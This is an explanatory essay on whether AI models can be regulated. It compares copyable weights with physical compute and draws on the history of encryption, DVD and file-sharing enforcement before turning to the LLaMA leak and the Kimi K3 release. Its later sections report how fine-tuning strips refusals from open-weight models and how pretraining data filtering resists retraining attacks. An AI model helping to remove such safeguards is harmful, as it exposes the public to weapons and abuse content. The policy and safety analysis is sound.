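# Can AI software be controlled? Copyable models, physical computers and the enforcement of AI rules

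## What is an AI model made of, and where is each part kept?

In most current law and news coverage, "AI model" means a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to compute an output, such as an answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. A developer starts with random numbers, feeds the network examples, and lets an algorithm adjust the numbers each time the output is wrong, until the outputs become useful. The numbers are called weights because each one sets how strongly one node of the network acts on another. Engineers also call them parameters.

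Governments have begun to write rules for these models, which has revived an old doubt about whether software can be regulated. The argument is that a model is a file, and files can be copied anywhere over the internet. The usual reply is that making a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which a state can find. Before testing either view, it helps to separate the meanings of "AI software". People use the phrase for at least four things: the methods developers use to build models, the program code, the weights, and the service that users reach over the internet.

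### Methods, code, weights and service

The methods are knowledge, and much of it is public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta built a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It gives the number of layers in the largest network (126), the mix of training text (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and languages other than English) and the formula that engineers fitted on small trial models to choose the size of the largest. The formula gave 402 billion parameters, and Meta built the model with 405 billion. Anyone can copy the published method by reading the paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that outsiders know little about how companies build most of the most advanced models. Unpublished methods are kept in internal documents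 and in the memories of staff.

Program code turns the methods into instructions for a machine. One body of code trains the model, and another, much smaller, runs the finished model. Developers keep code in private repositories or, for open projects, on public websites, and it can be copied as easily as any text. The code does little by itself, because a language model without its trained weights is a network of random numbers that produces gibberish.

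The training budget pays for the weights, which are stored as one or more files on servers. Copies exist even before training ends, because the computers save the state of the model at intervals so that a broken chip does not wipe out weeks of work. Each copy is exact, and making it leaves the original unchanged. How easily an outsider can get the weights depends on where the developer keeps the files and who can access that storage.

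A running service includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such a system may also include filters that block harmful requests or answers. It runs on machines in data centres. Users send text in and get text back, and the weights never leave the servers, so the operator can watch what users do, close an account, change the filters or switch the service off. Users cannot copy the service, but a competitor can copy some of its abilities without access to the weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

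### Training and inference

Developers make a model in two main steps. In pre-training, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this step takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer trains the resulting "base model" further on chosen examples and rewards good answers, so that it follows instructions and does well at tasks such as coding. Post-training has traditionally needed far less computing and far more human labour than pre-training. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

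Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, each time someone asks a question. One inference takes far less computing than a training run, but there are a great many of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI computing already went to inference, and cited an estimate of 90 percent for Amazon's cloud business. Inference's share has grown since then because newer "reasoning" systems write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and each step requires more inference.

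Both activities use compute, the field's term for either the chips themselves or the amount of calculation done with them. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom equivalents such as Google's TPUs. GPUs were first designed for drawing images but turned out to suit neural networks.

### How much calculation training takes

The unit of calculation is the FLOP, for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into a model, and for language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

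training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one; in English, Meta's tokens average about four characters. The 6 in the formula is roughly the number of operations training takes per weight for each token. Processing the token takes 2, because the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each weight should change to reduce the error takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

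The largest Llama model, Llama 3.1 405B, makes a good worked example. It dates from 2024 and is no longer near the frontier, but Meta published its figures, which developers of leading models seldom do now. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is also the total that Meta reports. Meta used Nvidia H100 chips, each of which managed about 400 trillion operations per second in the main phase of training. At that speed, a single chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at once, and that many would finish the same calculation in about 67 days if nothing broke. Developers need so many chips because they have to finish training within months. The chips must exchange results constantly while they work, so developers prefer to put them close together. Meta's were part of a cluster of about 24,000 inside one data-centre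 building.

The rule has to be adjusted for the many recent models that use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that applies the rule to a range of published models, counts only the active parameters in such cases. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, takes about as much calculation to train as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

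Lawmakers use training compute as a trigger for legal duties because anyone who knows two numbers can estimate it in advance. The European Union's guidelines, for example, start at 10²³ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

FLOP measure an amount of work. Comparing stocks of chips requires a measure of speed, which varies a good deal between chips. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research organisation Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. (An 8-bit number is short and imprecise, but good enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so fewer than 11,000 of them would match Meta's whole cluster by this measure. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it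 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

H100-equivalents are based on rated performance, and Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification sheet. Meta's engineers, who had strong reasons to use their hardware efficiently, got between 38 and 43 percent of its rated speed. Two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore get rather different amounts of training out of them.

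### How big the file is

The second sizing rule is simpler still:

file size ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes. Llama 3.1 405B then fills about 810 gigabytes, and the 8-billion-parameter version about 16. Anyone who has the file can shrink it by rounding the weights to fewer bits, a step known as quantisation. Nvidia, which publishes rounded versions of Meta's models, states in the description of NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* that going from 16 bits to 8 cuts both the disk space and the memory needed by about half. At 4 bits a weight takes half a byte, so the 8-billion-parameter model comes to

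8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes

or less than an ordinary DVD holds. Rounding costs some accuracy. Modular's *LLM quantization*, an engineering handbook, rates the loss at 4 bits as moderate, and describes accuracy at 2 bits as often poor. In practice files also run a little larger than the rule suggests, because engineers usually leave some parts of the network unrounded.

Applying the two rules to the three sizes of Llama gives these results. The figures for the two smaller models assume 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's training text.

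| Model | Training compute | File at 16 bits | File at 8 bits | File at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |

A model's file size is not a reliable guide to its training compute, partly because more training doesn't make the file bigger. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has as many parameters as the smallest Llama and a file of about the same size. But Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and *ÜberWeb* puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice that of the smallest Llama. Mixture-of-experts models have large files relative to their training compute, because the file has to contain every parameter, including those idle at any given moment. The trillion-parameter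 model above would therefore still fill two terabytes at 16 bits.

File size also sets a minimum on the hardware needed to run a model, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory for the model to answer at a useful speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the largest Llama, which was trained on sixteen thousand H100s, needs at least eleven to run at 16 bits per weight and three at 4 bits.

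### Open-weight and hosted models

Models fall into two broad kinds, depending on what the developer does with the finished file. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer chooses, and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other companies' programs send it requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a current example of an open-weight model and Anthropic's Claude as an example of a hosted, or closed, one. A developer can also publish a model's weights and sell access to a hosted version, and some models are used only inside the company that made them.

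Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most such releases leave out the training data and training code, so a recipient can run and modify the model but could not recreate it from scratch. They treat openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licence. The weights matter most for control, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it on new examples or remove its safeguards without the developer's help or knowledge.

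A model's life has four stages that matter for control. During training, the weights are still taking shape on the developer's chips. After training comes holding, when the file is finished and only the developer, or a cloud company storing it for the developer, has a copy. At release, the developer either publishes the file or opens a service. In the last stage, people run the model, on the developer's machines if it is hosted and on anybody's if it is open-weight. Holding continues after a hosted model is released, because the developer still has the only copies while millions of people use them.

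### Two claims about control

The following sections test two claims. The first is that nobody can recall copies of a model once its weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states this without qualification about open-weight models. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.AI, a company that itself publishes weights.

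The second claim is that training a frontier model depends on a few large physical sites, which a state can find and regulate. Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for it. Chips are physical objects that someone can count, track and refuse to sell, and only a handful of firms can produce the best ones. A big training run also needs thousands of these chips together in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Meta's 16,384 chips were rated at about 11 megawatts in total, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole site typically draws about twice as much power as its chips.

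These claims concern different stages of a model's life, so both can be true, though people tend to offer them as rival answers to the question of whether anyone can control AI. Sastry and colleagues accept much of the first claim. They turn to chips because they consider trained models, data and algorithms "inherently difficult to control". Both claims apply to Llama 3.1 405B. While Meta was training it, an official with the legal power to do so could have stopped the work by closing a single building. Meta published the weights on 23 July 2024, and closing the building after that date would not have removed any downloaded copies.

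## Why is software on the internet thought to be beyond control?

The belief that nobody can recall a published file is much older than language models. Its best-known expression is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties on the internet, wrote it in response to a US telecommunications law enacted in February 1996 that made it a crime to expose minors to "indecent" material online. He told governments that they had no sovereignty online and no means of enforcing any. Most of the text is about freedom, but people still repeat its claim that whatever the mind creates "can be reproduced and distributed infinitely at no cost". Barlow predicted that guard posts on the frontiers of cyberspace might hold for a short time but would then fail.

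In *Law And Borders*, the American legal scholars Johnson and Post (1996) argued that a state's power is tied to its territory, while internet traffic crosses borders unnoticed. There was too much traffic to inspect. US customs officials had generally given up, and claimed no right to make people declare what they sent by modem. A user determined to reach banned material could also make his connection appear to come from another country. Johnson and Post did qualify their conclusion, saying that controls were likely to prove futile "at least in countries that hope to participate in global commerce".

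They also argued that no country had a better claim than any other to rule the internet, and that states should mostly defer to rules made by the people who ran and used it. That concerns who ought to govern. The argument about who can govern rests on four premises, which Barlow, Johnson and Post scattered through their texts:

1. Copies are perfect and cost almost nothing to make.
2. Copies cross borders without passing a checkpoint.
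3. The people who hold copies are numerous and hard to identify.
4. Acting against some holders leaves the others with working copies, from which they can make more.

If all four hold, no state can remove every copy of a file once it has spread. Barlow, Johnson and Post went further, concluding that territorial governments could not effectively regulate what people did online. Their critics attacked this broader conclusion.

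### The replies

Barlow granted that governments would go on ruling "our bodies". Everyone who uses the internet has a body, a bank account and a computer, each located in some country, and Goldsmith built his answer on this in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). A state can seldom punish a foreign publisher who keeps no property on its territory, but it can penalise its own residents for obtaining the material, make local internet providers screen traffic, and regulate the hardware and software that people use to receive it. States had long treated foreign broadcasts this way. Goldsmith accepted that some people would get round all of these measures, but argued that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". His test was whether a rule makes an activity difficult or expensive enough for the regulator's purpose.

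Goldsmith did not claim that such regulation was wise, and one of his examples shows how clumsy it could be. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with offices in Germany, for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups only for Germans, so it blocked them for all its customers.

In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) challenged the assumption that the internet has a fixed nature. He listed four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", which online means software and hardware. He pointed out that countries need special laws against stealing cars and planes, which move easily, but not against stealing skyscrapers, which nobody can carry off. A digital article is harder to protect than a car, since its owner may never learn that someone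 has copied it. But people can copy files freely only because existing software permits it, and engineers could write software that does not. Lessig's example was the "trusted systems" of Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox, in which a machine releases a file only to other machines that enforce the owner's terms. Governments could bring about such designs sooner by regulating the few firms that wrote the important programs, such as the two companies that made 90 percent of web browsers at the time.

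This argument has a gap, which Lessig partly saw. He wrote in *The Laws of Cyberspace* that hackers might choose whether to obey the code, "but hackers are special". It would be fair to ignore such exceptions for most locks, but not for locks on files, because one skilled person can remove the lock and give the unlocked copy to everyone else.

By 2006 critics had a decade of evidence, which Goldsmith and Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, gathered in *Who Controls the Internet?*. *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, Gannon's review of the book, explains that its central mechanism is the intermediary, a firm that stands between publisher and reader and that a state can give orders to. The founders of SeaLand, a web-hosting business on a former offshore platform, hoped to put their customers' material beyond any country's law, but found that they still needed card companies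 to take payments and telecom companies to carry the traffic. National law also reached Yahoo in 2000, when a French court ordered it to keep auctions of Nazi memorabilia away from French users. Yahoo protested that it could not tell where its users were, but the plaintiffs showed that the technology for locating them had arrived during the case. Yahoo also had assets in France. Goldsmith acknowledged that the state could do nothing directly against a foreign publisher with no presence in France, and would have to work through French users, internet providers and financial firms.

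Movius (2007), another reviewer of the book, found the argument too complacent. Yahoo never sorted its users by country. It removed the items worldwide, so the strictest law in effect applied everywhere. Goldsmith and Wu also dismissed the importance of Chinese users who get past the censors, whom Movius thought might be crucial.

Who is right depends on what the state is trying to do. A government can tolerate a few thousand evaders if it wants to keep a political movement small, but not if it wants to keep a dangerous tool out of everybody's hands. Goldsmith came close to conceding this in an interview with Greg Ross of *American Scientist*. Asked how a bordered internet would deal with virus writing and password theft, he replied that these were hard for any institution to stop globally.

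### Four meanings of "effective control"

Much of this quarrel comes from using one word for four different results. A rule against a piece of software might achieve any of these:

- Preventing: nobody whom the rule excludes gets a working copy.
- Delaying: excluded people get a copy, but later than they otherwise would.
- Raising the cost: getting or using a copy takes more money, skill, time or legal risk, so fewer people do it.
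- Identifying and punishing: the state finds at least some of those who break the rule and penalises them.

A small calculation shows how far apart they can be. Suppose 1,000 people hold a banned file, and the state runs a campaign so good that each of them, independently, has a 99 percent chance of deleting it. The probability that no copy survives is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten people keep the file, and any of them can supply the rest again. As prevention the campaign is hopeless. It has also, at least for a while, reduced the number of holders by 99 percent, which would be a triumph if the aim were to protect sales or to limit how many people could misuse the file.

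Barlow's premises therefore give strong reason to doubt that prevention is possible. They give much less reason to doubt the other three results, which depend on how many people are willing to go to some trouble or take risks. Three long fights over software, all under way by the end of 1999, give some idea of how many people are.

### Encryption exports

US export rules once classed strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad needed a licence. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Others posted it on the internet, and people outside the United States soon had copies. Customs investigators opened a criminal inquiry in 1993, but prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging anyone. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book, and the government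 had not tried to stop it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student at Berkeley had written an encryption program that he wanted to publish, challenged the rules in court in 1995 with the EFF's backing. In *Bernstein v. United States* a federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. Their opinion did not last. The court withdrew it in order to rehear the case before a larger panel, the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before any rehearing took place, and a judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. (Whether weights, which no human can read, would count as speech is a harder question.)

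The rules failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, since they could install PGP. But the rules did affect the much larger number who never thought about encryption and used whatever came with their browser. Through most of the 1990s American companies shipped their browsers abroad with 40-bit keys, while customers at home could have 128-bit ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so the domestic version had 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, used idle computers to break a message encrypted with the export version in about eight days.

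So the government delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by several years, but this harmed American companies and ordinary users abroad. Some of the harm came later, because many web servers kept accepting the weakened keys long after the law had stopped requiring them. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using those keys.

### DeCSS

DVDs used a cruder version of Stefik's idea of machines that enforce the owner's terms. Film studios scrambled their discs with a method called CSS, and an industry association licensed the keys only to manufacturers whose players obeyed its conditions. The scheme was weak because every player had to contain a key. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, posted DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled the discs. He had made it with people he knew only online.

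The US government was already working on copyright for the internet in 1994 and 1995, according to *The Internet Threat*, a history of the period. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act followed in 1998 and, among other things, banned the distribution of tools for breaking copy protection. The studios used it to sue Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* and had put DeCSS on its website. In August 2000 a federal judge in New York barred Corley from posting the program and from knowingly linking to it elsewhere, and an appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. *Digital piracy debunked* quotes one of the appeal judges, Jon Newman, on the danger of "virtually unstoppable infringement". Newman treated this danger as a reason to act before a program spread, whereas Barlow had used the same observation to argue that governments should give up.

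The program had already spread. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem, and two programmers at MIT shortened the unscrambling method to a few lines. In California, the DVD association had sued a different group of people, who had posted the program online, for revealing a trade secret. A judge granted an injunction, but an appeals court threw it out in February 2004 because so many people had the program before the injunction that there was probably no secret left. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

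The law worked against programs sold in shops. In February 2004 a federal court ordered 321 Studios, an American company, to stop selling its popular program for copying DVDs, and the company closed that August. After that, Americans who wanted to copy a film had to find a free program, often a foreign one, and install it without help from any company that a studio could sue. Plenty of people did, and many more presumably did not bother, though nobody has a good count of either group. The studios kept selling DVDs for years with a lock they knew was broken.

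### File sharing

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' computers, but Napster's own servers kept the index of who had what, which made the service easy to stop. Record companies sued, an appeals court ruled largely in their favour in February 2001, and in July Napster switched the service off.

Replacements were already running. In March 2000, two programmers at an AOL subsidiary had released Gnutella, which needed no central index. AOL withdrew it within about a day, but other programmers worked out how it functioned from copies that had already been downloaded. Companies such as Grokster then distributed programs built on the same principle and argued that they had no index to police. Two lower courts agreed with them. In June 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes software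 with the aim of promoting infringement, and Grokster shut down that November. By then many users had moved to BitTorrent, an open method for swapping files that anyone can build into a program. It needs no company behind it, so the record companies had again lost the kind of defendant they had just learned to beat.

The record companies also sued users, starting in September 2003. They could identify people through their internet subscriptions, despite Barlow's claim that people online have no bodies. Investigators noted the network addresses of computers offering songs, and courts made internet providers disclose which customers were using them. By the end of 2008, when the industry gave up the campaign, it had pursued roughly 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who fought her case in court, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

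None of this made a popular song hard to find. US revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2010, though file sharing was only one of the causes. People eventually returned to legal services mostly because of convenience and price, which Lessig had counted among his four constraints. The preface to the online edition of *Mix, Burn & R.I.P* (2003), a German book about the music business, reports that Apple's download store sold 70 million songs within a year, while the American industry was suing thousands of file-sharers. Subscription streaming later did far more to bring people back. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because a legal service can compete more easily with a free one that might get its users sued. Barlow still stood by his declaration two decades on, and Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace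 Independence* (2016) suggests that the copyright wars were perhaps his strongest example. They are strong evidence that nobody could prevent copying, but also the best evidence against his claim that users were out of reach.

According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, other countries, particularly authoritarian ones, have become "increasingly effective at imposing their own values on the internet". Johnson and Post's exception for countries willing to forgo global commerce now looks too narrow, since China censors heavily and still trades globally.

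### How AI weights compare

Published weights satisfy Barlow's premises about as well as songs did. Weights are much larger files, but this matters less than one would expect because connections are faster. A 4-megabyte song took a Napster user with a 56-kilobit modem about ten minutes to download at best. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, rounded to 4 bits per weight, is a thousand times bigger, but downloads in a little more than five minutes over a 100-megabit connection. Even the 405-billion-parameter version at full size takes about 18 hours, which is slow but feasible. Size does rule out some older ways of distributing software, such as printing it on a T-shirt or in a book. Even the small Llama would fill more than a million pages.

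Hardware makes a larger difference. PGP, DeCSS and music players all ran on an ordinary home computer, so anyone who had the file could use it. The largest Llama needs several data-centre chips, so many people who could store it could not run it at a useful speed. A state that has lost track of the file may still be able to control the chips. Controlling those chips does not help with small models, which run on a laptop.

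Leading AI models are also harder to replace than earlier software. Replacing Napster took only a few programmers, and some had already written alternatives when a court closed it. A graduate student wrote Bernstein's program, and a teenager and his friends broke the DVD lock. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. A state that stopped one developer from building the next model would therefore face only a few possible replacements, all of them with offices and bank accounts. Delay is also more useful against AI models than against copied songs. A song from 1999 is as good as ever, but a model from 2024 has fallen well behind the best, even though it can still do everything it did then. If a rule keeps the newest models out of general circulation for a year, defenders have that year to prepare for what the models can do. Because newer models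 keep overtaking older ones, the rule has to be applied again to every generation.

Because people watch films at home, the studios also had to give every customer the scrambled film and every DVD player a key, and someone was eventually going to extract a key from a player. Some AI developers can avoid this problem by hosting their models and selling the answers without giving customers the weights. In Lessig's terms, the weights are about as hard to move as a skyscraper while they stay on servers the developer can guard, but easier to move than a plane once a thief copies them or the developer publishes them.

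## What control is left once a model's weights are published?

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama series, and tried to share the model's weights with researchers while keeping them from everyone else. The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta's announcement, invited applications from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Meta would decide each case separately, and the licence allowed only noncommercial use. But approved researchers received the files themselves, so the weights would stay restricted only if every recipient kept them private.

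Meta's control over who could download the models lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread over BitTorrent, which has no central operator to whom Meta could send a demand. Record companies had faced the same problem before. Someone else proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the link there, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. At 2 bytes per parameter, the four models fill about 236 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can download in a little over five hours.

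Meta did not deny the leak, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta also began sending takedown requests. One user's repository went offline, and Clément Delangue, who heads the popular model download site Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, where programmers share code, about a project for downloading LLaMA. Many users had copied the project, and Meta alleged that most of these copies infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

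Many repositories came down after one letter, but the removals were provisional. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that a user can contest a removal, and that GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. If Meta had sued, it might have had to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights. A court could have doubted this, because an algorithm had set the numbers rather than a person.

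The notices made the weights slightly harder to find for people who looked on GitHub first, but they had no effect on the torrents. In a letter of 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Mark Zuckerberg that anyone in the world could now get the full model, with no oversight. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and withdrew shortly after its release because it gave wrong answers. But neither Stanford nor Meta could switch off LLaMA on the computers of people who had got it from 4chan. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

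### A planned release

Three years later, Moonshot AI planned from the start to release Kimi K3's weights. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced the model in mid-July 2026 as a hosted service and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot published them late that evening, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3正式开源* (ifeng, 2026). US officials had accused the company of distilling American models and had threatened sanctions a few days earlier. Sanctions could still hurt Moonshot, but they would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

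K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA. Even at 4 bits per weight it would fill 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 H100s.

Independent rankings placed K3 close to the best hosted models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that, as of 24 July, K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, second on Vals AI's, and first on Frontend Code Arena. Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026) reported that K3 was far behind the frontier in an independent British test of hacking ability and was also weak at mathematics. A high overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a release is.

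The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in a report cited by Uren that the leading open-weight models of April 2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. If that gap holds, keeping the best models hosted gives defenders less than a year before open-weight models catch up.

### Why safeguards do not bind someone who holds the weights

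Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters that a hosted service puts around it. The refusals that the model learned in post-training do come with the weights, but the weights are numbers that the holder can change.

Changing a model's refusals takes little work, because post-training mainly affects how the model uses what it learned in pre-training and leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make refusals harder to remove, and finds that a few hundred steps of further training (rounds of adjustments to the weights), or fewer, can consistently undo these protections. Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident.

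The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Anthropic recently detected people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons and banned their accounts. CBS News points out that it could do this partly because Claude is a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot fix faults in copies it has already released. It can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

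In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how much skill it takes to remove a model's safeguards. The FT's full report appears in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Using free software and no specialist hardware, the FT stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. The altered model then answered questions about a lethal poison, which the original had refused to do. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowd, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories depicting child sexual abuse.

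The test shows that the refusals are gone, but not that the answers would help a poisoner. The report does not say how accurate the answers were, and some facts about poisons are in reference books. Its figures on scale come from the software's author, who said that people had used the software to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. One user or automated program may download the same file repeatedly, so the number of downloads is not the number of users. Still, altered models are easy to find. CBS News found more than 8,000 listed on Hugging Face under a common search term for them.

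Google told the FT that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own rigorously before release. A person close to Meta also described a check made before release, saying the company withholds any version it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk enough.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If retraining can uncover what a model knows, a developer could try to keep it from ever learning the dangerous parts. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this with biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some of the models learned from text that excluded material that might help someone make a biological weapon.

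The researchers built the filter in two stages. First, a simple program searched every document for suspect terms on a list. Documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 90 percent of the total, passed the filter. A small language model then checked whether the rest actually contained the unwanted kind of content. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents.

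The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reasoning and reading.

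O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this attack as models protected by the best post-training methods. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly broke the other protections.

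This is the strongest result so far for a safeguard that travels with the file, but the attack was small compared with the original training. For a given model, the calculation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the attack needed only

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05 percent

of what training had taken. It ran for about 17 hours on two chips. The researchers concede that anyone able to carry out a hundred steps could almost certainly go on for thousands more. They suspect that good material to train on would be harder to get than computing. The data and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. How much of it an attacker would need is unknown.

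Filtered models can also use information supplied to them, and they did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the question. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped against this, but none of the defences withstood a combination of retraining and supplied text. This weakness is more serious because many current systems search the web themselves. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the text with a search tool gains little from having a model read it. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a technical paper the reader could not follow alone.

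Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues think it can suppress precise knowledge found in few documents, but not tendencies such as writing abuse, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Hacking knowledge is probably hard to filter out too, because much of it is ordinary programming. The experiments covered only small text models, which were weaker than other open models of their size, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The results don't show whether a model as large as K3 could work out the missing biology from the remaining training data.

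### Whom the law can still reach

After a release the state can still act against the people and firms it can identify.

Download sites are the easiest to find. Meta used copyright against them in 2023, but that does not work for a planned release, because the developer's own licence lets people download the file. A government that wanted K3 removed would need a law against K3 or models like it. Sites also have their own rules. GitHub told the FT that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that someone could use to build malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours when the person shown in them complains, but it does not require them to remove the model that made the images.

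Authorities can take legal action against businesses that run an open-weight model for customers, because these businesses can be identified and usually have money to lose. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 16 popular websites that "undress" people in photographs, and several of the sites went offline. An amendment to the European Union's AI Act, in force since July 2026, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Companies that break the Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone making such images at home is a matter for national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing intimate deepfakes without consent.

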